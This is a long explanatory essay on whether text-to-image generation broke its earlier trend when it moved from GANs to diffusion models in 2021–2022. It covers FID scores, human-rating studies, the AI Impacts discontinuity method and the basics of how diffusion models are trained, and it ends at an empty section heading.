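# Text-to-image generation from GANs to diffusion models, 2021 to 2022: trend break or steady progress?

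## What happened in 2021 and 2022, and what would count as a break?

Text-to-image programs produce a picture from a written description, called the prompt. When the American laboratory OpenAI presented DALL-E in January 2021, its pictures measured 256 by 256 pixels and many were blurry. Nineteen months later, in August 2022, anyone with a good graphics card could download and run Stable Diffusion, a model that drew detailed pictures of 512 by 512 pixels and followed the prompt fairly closely. Most researchers in the field worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs) from 2014 until about 2020, but by the summer of 2022 most of the leading systems were diffusion models.

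Rapid improvement in text-to-image generation during 2021 and 2022 isn't enough to establish a trend break, because the field may already have been improving at that pace. Steady progress can also look like a sudden leap to people who weren't following it. Identifying a break requires a way to score images and a rule for how far a gain must exceed the earlier pace to count as one.

### The model families

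A GAN is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator classes as real, and after training, engineers keep only the generator. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the idea in 2014. By 2020, the chip company Nvidia had GANs whose output was indistinguishable from photographs, according to Zentralwerkstatt's *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* (2022), a timeline on a blog. That holds for faces, but researchers of the late 2010s, who mainly tested GANs on neatly aligned portraits, had limited success with more varied subjects.

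An autoregressive image model treats a picture as a sequence. A separate network compresses the image into a grid of tokens, each a code for a small patch, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. DALL-E worked this way. Its sequence began with the caption, so it generated an image by continuing from the user's text. OpenAI trained it on 250 million images with accompanying text.

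A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Gallon, Jentzen and von Wurstemberger (2024) describe it as two processes in *An overview of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*. The forward process adds a little noise to a training image at each of many steps, until almost only noise remains. The backward process starts with pure noise and reverses these steps. Training adjusts its parameters until its state at each step has about the same distribution as the forward process at that step. The trained model makes a new image by running the backward process on random noise. Most of the systems below also use guidance, a change to the sampling that pushes each step towards the requested caption but makes the images somewhat less varied.

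CLIP, which OpenAI released alongside DALL-E, scores how well an image fits a piece of text but doesn't generate images. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and another turns the text into a list of the same length. Training moves the lists for an image and its own caption close together and moves the lists for mismatched pairs apart, so the closeness of two lists serves as the score. During 2021 Katherine Crowson, working with very modest means, published notebooks that used CLIP to steer an existing image generator towards a prompt. OpenAI later built DALL-E 2 around CLIP's representation of images, and researchers used CLIP to grade the output of other models.

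### The systems

The table gives the month in which each system first became public.

| Date | System | Developer | Model family | Who could use it at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | DALL-E | OpenAI | Autoregressive | Nobody outside OpenAI; a smaller replication, DALL-E mini, followed in July 2021 |
| May 2021 | Guided diffusion (the paper *Diffusion models beat GANs on image synthesis*) | OpenAI | Diffusion; draws named categories, not sentences | Anyone able to run the code and weights |
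| December 2021 | GLIDE | OpenAI | Diffusion | Anyone, but only a smaller model trained on filtered data |
| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | OpenAI | Diffusion, with CLIP | People on a waiting list; everyone from September 2022 |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Google | Diffusion | Nobody outside Google |
| June 2022 | Parti | Google | Autoregressive | Nobody outside Google |
| July 2022 | Midjourney (open beta) | Midjourney | Unpublished, probably diffusion | Anyone with an account on the chat service Discord |
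| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Stability AI, with academic partners | Diffusion | Anyone; the weights were free to download |

Some of these dates are uncertain. Zentralwerkstatt dates the guided diffusion paper to June 2021 and GLIDE to only a few weeks before DALL-E 2. Both dates fit the papers' later revisions better than their first appearance. This affects any measure of speed, because the step from GLIDE to DALL-E 2 took either a few weeks or nearly four months, depending on which date is used. The models are also older than their papers. Alex Irpan (2022), a machine-learning researcher, estimates as a rule of thumb that a model has existed for a month, often more, by the time its paper is public.

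The table contains no GANs, but not every system in it is a diffusion model. Google published Parti, an autoregressive model, a month after Imagen, and the two scored about the same on the usual benchmark. All eight systems are now well behind the state of the art, and the ranking of the model families has also changed. OpenAI returned to an autoregressive model for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025.

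### Scores from a formula and scores from people

The number that researchers reported most often in these years was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. One passes every image through Inception, an image classifier from Google, and records the 2,048 numbers, called features, that come out just before the classifier's final layer. Then one fits a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, to each batch. A Gaussian has a mean m, which here is the average of each feature, and a covariance matrix C, which holds how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With m1 and C1 for the real images and m2 and C2 for the generated ones,

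FID = ‖m1 − m2‖² + Tr(C1 + C2 − 2(C1 C2)^(1/2))

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The squared distance between the means is large if the generated images are wrong on average. The trace term is large if they vary too little, too much or in the wrong directions, so a generator that draws one perfect dog over and over gets a poor score. With a single feature the trace term reduces to (s1 − s2)², where s is the standard deviation. If real images had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and generated images had mean 1 and standard deviation 2, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2. Two identical Gaussians give 0, and lower is better.

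The usual test set for text-to-image models was COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Developers generated images for many thousands of its captions and compared them as a batch with the real photographs. In most cases the test was zero-shot, meaning that the model had not trained on COCO. But the FID formula doesn't use the captions, so a model would get the same score if its pictures were shuffled and every one sat under the wrong caption. FID also has other faults that affect whether it can show a break at all.

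So developers also asked people to compare images side by side. A rater sees two images that different models made for the same prompt and picks one. A model's preference rate is the share of comparisons it wins, and 50% means raters have no overall preference. Researchers ask about realism and prompt fidelity separately because an image can do well on one and fail the other. For example, a realistic image of a blue cube on a red cube doesn't match the prompt "a red cube on a blue cube". If researchers asked only which image was better, each rater would weigh the two qualities in their own way, and the results wouldn't show which one had improved.

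DALL-E 2's ratings depend heavily on the model it is compared with. Papernotes' *DALL-E 2*, an unsigned summary of the research, reports that it was preferred to the original DALL-E 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% for caption matching. Against GLIDE, it nearly tied on photorealism (48.9%), lost slightly on caption similarity (45.3%) and won clearly only on the diversity of its images (70.5%). DALL-E 2 therefore looks like a great leap in April 2022 when compared only with DALL-E, but most of the gain in realism seems to have come with GLIDE the previous December, when hardly anyone outside the field noticed.

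### A jump measured in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their own trends. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures these leaps in years, a unit that works for both bridges and explosives. The method takes the best value on record at each date and calculates the average rate of progress up to the previous record. It then calculates how many years the trend would have needed to produce the new gain, and subtracts the years that actually passed. In the group's example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The trend would have needed 100 years to produce that gain of 200, but only five passed, so the invention arrived 95 years early.

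A gain that is at least ten years early counts as a substantial discontinuity, and one that is at least a hundred years early counts as a large one. The group also applies some rules of thumb. It requires at least two earlier points, because otherwise there is no trend to depart from, and it treats the earlier curve as a straight line or an exponential unless it is very clearly something else. It subtracts elapsed time from the total, so a measure that stalls for a long time and then catches up with its old trend does not count as a discontinuity. The group calls a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was tidy enough for the departure to be clear.

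Suppose, as a toy example, that the best FID in some field has been falling by 10% a year and stands at 20, and a new model halves it to 10. At the old rate, the score would have fallen to 18, 16.2, 14.6 and so on, taking ln(0.5) / ln(0.9) ≈ 6.6 years to reach 10. If the previous record was a year old, the new model is about 5.6 years early.

Most people would call that result dramatic, but it falls well short of a ten-year jump. To qualify as substantial, the new model would have had to cut the score from 20 to about 6.3. The threshold is much harder to reach in a faster-moving field. If the score had been falling by 30% a year, a ten-year jump would mean a drop from 20 to about 0.4, close to perfection. A large discontinuity, on the 10% trend, would need an FID of about 0.0005. These thresholds come from a study that includes ships and cathedrals, whose records span centuries, whereas GANs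 were less than seven years old when OpenAI presented DALL-E.

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, turned most of the field to deep learning. Yet AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that it was not a ten-year discontinuity in the contest's error rate, or in the logarithm or inverse of that rate, measured against the two years of earlier contest data. An advance can therefore reorganise a research field and still miss the ten-year threshold. For image generation, the number of years of earlier progress a gain represents is more informative than whether it counts as "substantial". In a field this young, a gain worth four or five years would be a real departure.

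In the case studies, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one substantial discontinuity. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain one, so it treats this frequency as an upper bound. Only 20 of the 88 discontinuities it counted were robust, because most stood out from trends that were too uneven or too sparsely recorded to be confident about.

In several of the cases, the pace of progress changed, which a jump measured in years does not capture. The first jet-propelled car was not far ahead of the land speed record, but it came just before the rate of progress rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Similarly, image generation could have improved faster after diffusion models overtook GANs, even if there was no large jump when they did.

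### How the verdict depends on the choices

The researcher's choices in applying this method can determine the answer. In an invented example, a score where lower is better falls from 80 in 2017 to 40 in 2018, 22 in 2019, 20 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. The table shows how early the 2021 score arrived under six equally simple calculations.

| Scale | Trend measured from 2017 | Trend measured from 2019 |
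|---|---|---|
| The score itself | half a year late | 4 years early |
| Logarithm of the score | half a year early | 6.3 years early |
| Inverse of the score | 3 years early | 10 years early |

The score had been falling by 20 points a year since 2017 but by only 2 points a year since 2019, so a 10-point fall in one year is either half a year's progress or five years' progress, depending on the starting year. On a logarithmic scale, which compares percentage changes, the halving is much larger than the previous year's 9% fall. The same five numbers can therefore be used to support both "behind schedule" and "a break that meets the ten-year threshold".

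The straight line also works poorly for a score that cannot go below zero. At 2 points a year, a score of 20 would reach zero in ten years, so even a perfect model released one year later would be only nine years early. Choosing this scale therefore rules out a substantial break before anyone looks at the data. That is a fairly good reason to prefer the logarithm for FID, and AI Impacts likewise leans towards an exponential curve where the shape is ambiguous. Reporting only the logarithm would be a bad idea, however, because it makes small differences near zero look huge.

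The choice of trend also matters in real data. In AI Impacts' case studies, the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven discontinuities of between ten and a hundred years if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none above ten years if one fits a hyperbola. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. Land speed records contain no ten-year jump if one fits a single straight line, but four if one fits several shorter lines.

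The choice of what to measure matters at least as much. Nuclear weapons brought a jump in energy per weight of explosive equal to roughly seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but it is unclear whether they improved energy per dollar at all. For image generation, realism on faces, realism on arbitrary scenes, prompt fidelity, cost per picture and the number of people with access are all fair measures of how good the technology had become, and they did not necessarily improve together. Access certainly jumped in the summer of 2022, but largely because companies decided to open their systems to the public.

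### The case for a break and the case for continuity

Nobody seems to have published a calculation of this kind for the change from GANs to diffusion. The AI Impacts collection has no case study of image generation, and its last substantial update, in April 2020, came before every system in the table. There are only arguments, some about image generators and some about AI in general.

Irpan comes closest to saying plainly that there was a break. In October 2022 he wrote that the advance had come from "an entirely different paradigm" rather than a better GAN. He argued that many people will try a new paradigm on their own problems, and some will break through where the old tools had stalled. He expected diffusion to rank with ResNet, the 2015 network design that spread through nearly all of machine learning, and wrote that the jump looked discontinuous to him. This was an impression, and it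 concerned diffusion's effect on the whole field, including audio, video and 3D models. In the same essay he describes diffusion as "building up steam" until classifier-free guidance, the most widely used form of guidance, unlocked the results of 2022. That sounds more like a gradual build-up with one decisive addition than a sudden break.

There is a stronger case than the one he made. GANs had become excellent at portraits but struggled with everything else, so anyone extrapolating from their progress would have predicted better portraits. Instead, a new system could draw almost any scene a user described. On this view, the benchmark scores understate the change because they measure how closely pictures resemble photographs, and the novelty was the range of things users could ask for.

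The case for steady progress rests on the intermediate systems. DALL-E could draw from open-ended prompts in January 2021, hobbyists were using CLIP to steer image generators within months, and GLIDE was about as realistic as DALL-E 2 in the ratings above. Several groups then reached similar quality at nearly the same time, one of them without diffusion. Larger models and more data may explain most of the remaining improvement without a trend break.

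Two writers argued along these lines in 2022. In *Scaling Image Generation Will Work*, Gwern answered a reader who asked how many of DALL-E 2's weaknesses more computing power and data would fix. Those weaknesses included lettering, realistic faces and scenes with several objects in a set arrangement. Gwern replied that the scaling curves, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, had not levelled off for images or for almost anything else. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, drew a similar conclusion from Imagen. Alexander had bet that image models would learn to put the right attributes on the right objects in complicated scenes. Imagen still failed some of his prompts, but it at least associated the lipstick with the fox in one of them, which DALL-E 2 had not done. He took this as some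 evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. His evidence was a handful of pictures, and he later withdrew the claim to have won.

However, Gwern and Alexander were both considering what would come after DALL-E 2. There could still have been a break in 2021, even though image models kept improving after April 2022 without another change of method. Their arguments count against the idea that 2022 was special, but have little bearing on the move from GANs to diffusion.

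These remarks reflect an older dispute about AI in general. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that very powerful AI will come after slightly less powerful AI, which will already have changed the world a great deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of sudden and dangerous advances in AI, discussed the essay with him passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). The essay makes no forecast for image generators, but one passage has a fairly definite implication for them. Christiano holds that progress is smooth on whatever people are optimising, and that features nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". In his example, evolution did not optimise chimpanzees for usefulness, so the gap in usefulness between chimpanzees and humans does not show what engineers will produce when they aim for usefulness.

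For image generation, Christiano's view predicts smooth progress in FID on the standard benchmarks, because laboratories had competed on them for years. It allows a jump in the ability to follow open-ended prompts, because few people had invested much money in that before 2021. A leap in prompt fidelity from DALL-E onwards would therefore be only weak evidence against his view, while many years' worth of progress at once in FID on ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs, would be strong evidence against it.

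Yudkowsky denies that smooth inputs imply smooth results. He argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than a tenth of the effect. His example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, which he says contained very little that was new but still broke the trend in Go performance. He also expects that after any upheaval, someone will find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. GLIDE would fit that description fairly well. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his argument that progress may look gradual in retrospect, once one knows which measure to graph, even if it didn't in advance. A commenter there went further, arguing, again about AlphaGo, that one can always look back and find some measure or period that fits a straight line.

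The invented score above supports the commenter's complaint, which applies in both directions, since it is just as easy to pick a scale and a starting year that produce a break. An analysis should therefore use the measures that researchers were already reporting before 2021, keep the intermediate systems in the series, and repeat the calculation on more than one scale and from more than one starting year. A break that holds up under all these checks is credible, but one that appears only on a favourable scale, or only if GLIDE is omitted, probably isn't. Open-ended prompts are harder to assess because few systems before DALL-E could be scored on them at all, and with fewer than two earlier points there is no trend for a new model to break.

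## How fast were GANs improving before 2021?

Before DALL-E, GAN progress is best documented for faces. Between 2017 and 2019, a group at Nvidia published three face generators with FID scores, all producing images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which is enough to fit a trend. But the record is short, and faces suited GANs unusually well.

### The objective and how training fails

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, wrote the contest between the generator G and the discriminator D as one formula:

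min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from z. D(x) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that x is real, and E means the average over many images. Training adjusts the discriminator to make V large, by giving real images probabilities near 1 and generated images probabilities near 0, and adjusts the generator to make V small. If every real image gets 0.9 and every generated one gets 0.1, V is 2 ln 0.9, or about −0.21. If the discriminator can't distinguish real images from generated ones and gives them all 0.5, V drops to 2 ln 0.5, or about −1.39.

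That lower value is the best result a generator can achieve against a perfect discriminator. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data(x) and p_g(x) are the probabilities of image x among real and generated images. An image three times as likely among the real ones gets 0.75. With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. So in theory the game ends with a generator that reproduces the full variety of the training data.

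The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that training can reshape the generator's distribution directly. In practice, engineers adjust the weights of two neural networks in turn. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that the proof depends on convexity and so doesn't apply to these networks.

GAN training can fail early, when the generated images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them all. A discriminator typically converts an internal score into a probability that the image is real, using an S-shaped curve. If a generated image gets a probability of 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D(G(z))) with respect to that score is only 0.01 in size, so the generator gets almost no training signal. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead maximising log D(G(z)), whose slope at the same point is 0.99.

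Another problem is mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the data. Suppose a generator of handwritten digits produces convincing 1s but no 8s. The 1s can pass a discriminator that scores one picture at a time, because no single picture shows that the 8s are missing. The discriminator can learn to give all 1s lower scores because there are too many of them, but then the generator may switch to producing 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in 2014, calling it "the Helvetica scenario", and expected it when the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator.

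*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) introduced a test for mode collapse, in which a generator produces only some of the kinds of image in its training data. Each test image combines three random digits, one per colour channel, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and the score is the number of combinations the generator produces. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, ran the test with a deliberately small discriminator of about 500 parameters. The original GAN produced 31 of the 1,000 combinations on average. Unrolling, which lets the generator anticipate the discriminator's next few updates, raised that to 372. WGAN-GP, a 2017 GAN with a different loss function, reached 640, and the group's own changes brought it to between 857 and 881. Networks of ordinary size easily cover all 1,000 combinations,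 so the test measures progress in training methods under hard conditions. Mode collapse persisted in GANs trained on photographs, which have far more than 1,000 kinds of content.

### From 32 pixels to 1,024

The 2014 paper tested its GANs on handwritten digits, small grey faces and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide. It claimed only that the samples were competitive with those of other methods. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) introduced DCGAN in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*. DCGAN built both networks from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, so a network needn't learn to recognise an edge separately in each part of the image. It also used batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network on a common scale. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements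 in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) rates the gain in stability as DCGAN's biggest contribution. FID did not exist until 2017, so neither paper has an FID score to plot on the curve.

Larger pictures made training even harder, because fine detail gives the discriminator more ways to spot a fake and limited memory forces engineers to train on fewer images at a time. Progressive GAN, the model in the 2017 Nvidia paper, starts with images of 4 by 4 pixels. Once training at that size settles, engineers gradually fade in new layers in both networks to double the resolution, and they repeat this until the output reaches 1,024 by 1,024. The networks learn the general layout of a face first and the skin and hair later. Karras and colleagues estimated that this made training at full size about 5.4 times as fast. They also gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary,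 which makes a collapsed generator easier to detect.

StyleGAN followed in December 2018, in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018). Earlier GANs fed random numbers only into the generator's first layer. StyleGAN passed them through a separate eight-layer network and used the result to set the "style" at every layer of the generator. The early layers control pose and face shape, while the late ones control colours and fine texture. Extra random noise at each layer determines details such as the placement of single hairs. The paper also introduced FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs with more variety in age, background and accessories than CelebA-HQ, the set of 30,000 celebrity faces made for Progressive GAN.

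StyleGAN's pictures often had blobs that looked like water droplets. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blobs to one of the generator's normalisation steps and replaced it. They also found that with progressive growing, a generated head's teeth stayed lined up with the camera when the head turned. Their new model, StyleGAN2, instead keeps one network layout throughout training, with shortcuts from each resolution to the output and more capacity in its highest-resolution layers.

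| Model | First public | FID on CelebA-HQ | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | October 2017 | 7.30 (7.79 in the StyleGAN paper's re-run) | 8.04 (re-run for the StyleGAN paper) |
| StyleGAN | December 2018 | 5.17 | 4.40 |
| StyleGAN2 | December 2019 | not in its main tables | 2.84 |

### The yearly rate

The series changes dataset halfway. CelebA-HQ has scores for only two models, and the single interval between them is too little to show a trend. FFHQ has scores for three, but it did not exist when Progressive GAN came out, so the first score comes from a re-run of Progressive GAN about a year later. The calculation below dates that score to October 2017, when the method became public. It also includes StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 scores on LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by subject, and expresses each improvement as a constant percentage fall in the score per year.

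| Subject | FID | Months | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, CelebA-HQ | 7.30 to 5.17 | 14 | 26% |
| Faces, FFHQ | 8.04 to 4.40 | 14 | 40% |
| Faces, FFHQ | 4.40 to 2.84 | 12 | 35% |
| Cars | 3.27 to 2.32 | 12 | 29% |
| Cats | 8.53 to 6.93 | 12 | 19% |
| Horses | 3.83 to 3.43 | 12 | 10% |
| Churches | 4.21 to 3.86 | 12 | 8% |

On FFHQ the score fell by about 38% a year over the whole 26 months. That is fast, and quite steady for a field in which each step came from a redesign. But the estimate rests on three models from one group, so it could be quite inaccurate. The CelebA-HQ results give some idea of the noise, since starting from the re-run's 7.79 changes the rate there from 26% to 30%.

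Much of the first step also had little to do with StyleGAN's new design. Karras and colleagues first improved the old Progressive GAN with longer training, better settings and smoother resizing between layers, and on FFHQ they replaced its loss with the one that Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested in 2014. These changes took the FFHQ score from 8.04 to 5.25, about three quarters of the total gain, and the rest came from the new architecture. Comparing only the published models therefore exaggerates the effect of the style-based generator.

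GANs improved faster on faces than they did in general. In the year between StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, FID fell by more than a third on faces but by only 8% on churches. A forecast based on the face papers would have been too optimistic for most other subjects, even ones as narrow as horses.

### Could people tell?

A lower FID matters little if people can still spot the fakes immediately. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) introduced a standard test of whether they can. In the simpler version, each evaluator saw 50 real and 50 generated images, one at a time and without a time limit, and labeled each as real or fake. The score was the share of wrong answers, so 50% meant that evaluators were guessing. The researchers recruited a separate group of 30 evaluators online for each model and paid them for each correct answer. To qualify, evaluators first had to classify at least 65% of both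 real and fake images correctly. In a second version, each image appeared for between a tenth of a second and a second, and the score was the shortest exposure at which people could still judge reliably.

For faces of only 64 by 64 pixels, the error rates rose very quickly. WGAN-GP and BEGAN, both from the spring of 2017, fooled people 3.8% and 10.0% of the time. Progressive GAN reached 40.3% that October, and StyleGAN reached 50.7% at the end of 2018, which left the measure no room to rise further, at least at that size. Most of the rise came within about seven months of 2017, a sharper jump than any in the FID series.

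At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, where flaws are easier to see, the human error rate for StyleGAN was 19.0%. It rose to 27.6% with the truncation trick, which keeps the random inputs close to their average and so makes the faces more typical and less varied. The same trick worsened the FID from 4.4 to 13.8. Across the six face models that Zhou and colleagues tested, FID and human error were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of −0.03), though six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

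StyleGAN2 seems to have closed most of the remaining gap. In Nightingale and Farid's (2022) *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, participants could not tell its faces from real ones and rated the synthetic faces as more trustworthy. Lancaster University's press release, *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, also uses the milder phrase "nearly indistinguishable". StyleGAN2 dates from December 2019, so GANs had probably reached this level on faces by then, more than two years before the study appeared. We can't compute a rate of improvement from HYPE's 19% or 28% to this result, because the two studies used different procedures and HYPE's participants all had some skill at spotting fakes.

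Newer generators have not clearly produced more realistic faces than StyleGAN2. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, participants classified 37% of real faces and only 21% of faces from a diffusion model as real, so the fakes were less convincing than photographs. ChatGPT's faces were much more convincing in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, where participants recognised only 20% of them as synthetic. The two results can't be used to rank the model families, but StyleGAN2's faces were already realistic enough to leave little room for a large improvement.

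### Why faces were easier than scenes

The Nvidia group had made its face data very regular. For CelebA-HQ, Karras and colleagues located the eyes and mouth in about 200,000 photographs, rotated each picture to make the face upright, and cropped it to a square at least four times as wide as the distance between the eyes. They cleaned up and enlarged the images with two neural networks, blurred the edges where they had to extend a background, and kept the best 30,000. FFHQ is more varied, but its faces are also aligned and cropped. Every picture in such data has one large object in the middle, with eyes, nose and mouth in nearly the same places. The teeth that stayed lined up with the camera suggest that Progressive GAN relied on this regularity.

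StyleGAN's FID on cats was 8.53, nearly twice its FID on the face portraits in FFHQ. The StyleGAN paper attributes the worse result on cats to the variation in poses, zoom levels and backgrounds. FID values from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, but this explanation fits the slower progress on cats in the table above.

Scenes are harder still because the number and kind of objects vary between pictures. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) checked which objects GANs leave out. They used a network to label every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images with one of 336 object classes, then compared the totals. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms left out people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

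The researchers then took real photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for the closest picture that the generator's later layers could produce. The full generator can't produce anything that its later layers can't, so if an object is missing from the best match, the whole model probably can't produce it. The people and fences were missing entirely rather than smudged, and the rest of the picture still looked good. This is a mild form of mode collapse, and it makes sense given the objective, because a badly drawn person makes a picture easy to recognize as fake, while a church with nobody in front of it looks normal.

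Coverage was improving, however. Bau and colleagues put the object totals into the same formula as FID and found a distance of 428.4 for bedrooms generated by WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. The drop between Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, both Nvidia models, is equivalent to about 68% a year, faster than any FID in the table. StyleGAN still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people, but the improvement is evidence against the idea that GANs had stalled on everything except portraits.

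Coverage was incomplete even on faces. The StyleGAN2 paper reports recall, an estimate of the share of training images that the generator could have produced. Recall rose from 0.40 for StyleGAN to 0.49 for StyleGAN2, so by this estimate StyleGAN2 still couldn't produce about half of the faces in its training set, FFHQ. People who couldn't tell its faces from photographs were judging only the faces it generated, so they couldn't have noticed this gap.

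HYPE shows how far realism lagged on harder subjects. Zhou and colleagues also tested images of single ImageNet categories at 128 by 128 pixels. Lemons generated by BigGAN, a large class-conditional GAN from 2018, fooled people about 20% of the time, but its baseball players fooled them only about 2% of the time. The older SN-GAN scored 2.8% on baseball players, so BigGAN showed no measurable progress over it on pictures of people doing something.

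### What a reader in 2020 could have predicted

If it had kept falling by 38% a year, the FFHQ score would have dropped from 2.84 to about 1.8 by the end of 2020 and 1.1 by the end of 2021. A straight line through the first and last scores reaches zero as early as February 2021. On either projection, face generation was nearly finished as a research problem. In 2017, the Progressive GAN paper had described "a long way to true photorealism" in general but said convincing realism might be within reach on CelebA-HQ. Face generation reached that level about two years later.

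This makes faces a poor place to look for a break in 2021 or 2022. To be five years ahead of the trend in December 2020, a new model would have needed an FID of about 0.16 on FFHQ. Few people would have noticed the difference, because people already mistook StyleGAN2's faces for photographs. A careful reader could also have expected images of cats, cars and bedrooms to keep improving, mostly at a slower pace, and perhaps GANs to start generating the wardrobes they had left out. That reader would have had much less reason to expect good images of baseball players.

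The trend doesn't measure progress in following prompts, because these generators didn't take any. Their input was a list of random numbers. Users of StyleGAN could copy the pose of one generated face onto another, but they couldn't ask for a woman of sixty in a green hat. Each model could also generate only the subject of its training set. The Progressive GAN team, for example, trained a separate network for each of LSUN's 30 categories. In its outlook, the StyleGAN2 paper called for GANs that need less training data, especially where the images vary a lot, and did not mention language. Some other researchers had built GANs that generated images from captions, and only their results could show whether DALL-E followed sentences better than earlier progress would predict.

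## How does a diffusion model turn a caption into an image?

StyleGAN2 and its predecessors turned random numbers into a picture in a single pass through a network. A diffusion model also starts from random numbers, but it runs its network many times, removing a little noise on each pass. This basic process doesn't involve language. Engineers later made it follow captions by adding guidance and a text encoder, a network that turns the caption into numbers.

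### Adding noise

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) described the method that most later systems built on. Ho and colleagues scaled pixel values to lie between −1 and 1 and added noise in 1,000 steps. Each step moves the pixel values slightly toward zero and adds random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The variance of the added noise, β, rises evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. They fixed these variances in advance, so the noise-adding half of the process needs no training.

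Independent bell curves add up to another bell curve, so a program can jump straight to any step t:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original image, ε is a fresh array of random numbers of the same size, and a_t is the product of (1 − β) over all steps up to t. After 100 steps, the image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise has a weight of 0.32. After 250 steps, the two weights are about equal, at 0.72 and 0.69. After all 1,000 steps, the image's weight is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the image remains.

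### Predicting the noise

Training needs no second network. For each example, the program picks an image and a step number at random, draws the noise ε and mixes image and noise with the formula above. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. If e(x_t, t) is its prediction, the loss is the average squared error:

L = E[‖ε − e(x_t, t)‖²]

If a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and its noise at step 250 is −1, its noisy value is 0.72 × 0.5 − 0.69 × 1 = −0.33. If the network predicts noise of −0.8, the squared error is 0.04. Solving the mixing formula for x_0 with this prediction gives an estimated clean value of (−0.33 + 0.69 × 0.8) / 0.72 ≈ 0.31. Many combinations of clean value and noise would give −0.33, so the network can't predict the noise from one pixel alone. It relies on the surrounding pixels and on regularities in the training images.

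The full theory gives a loss that weights the 1,000 steps differently. Ho and colleagues dropped those weights, which put less emphasis on the steps with very little noise, where the task is easy. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, this change improved the FID from 13.51 to 3.17, although the full loss gave a slightly better statistical fit to the data.

### Why training is more stable than a GAN's

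A GAN's generator learns from a discriminator that keeps changing, so an adjustment that helps now may be useless later. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that the program added. That noise doesn't depend on the current state of any network, so training is ordinary regression, and a falling loss means that the predictions are improving.

*Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) lists this "stationary training objective" among the attractions of diffusion, along with better coverage of the data. The objective contributes to that coverage by discouraging mode collapse. A GAN trained on digits can do well in training without ever drawing an 8, but a diffusion model that couldn't denoise an 8 would incur a large error every time one came up.

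A fixed target doesn't guarantee stability, however. When Ho and colleagues let the network learn the variance of each denoising step as well as its mean, training became unstable and the samples got worse. Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal later made learned variances work by restricting them to a range between two values known from the theory. Good coverage also has a drawback, because the network must model everything in the data, including details nobody can see. In Ho and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, more than half of the information needed to encode an image exactly described imperceptible differences.

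### Removing the noise

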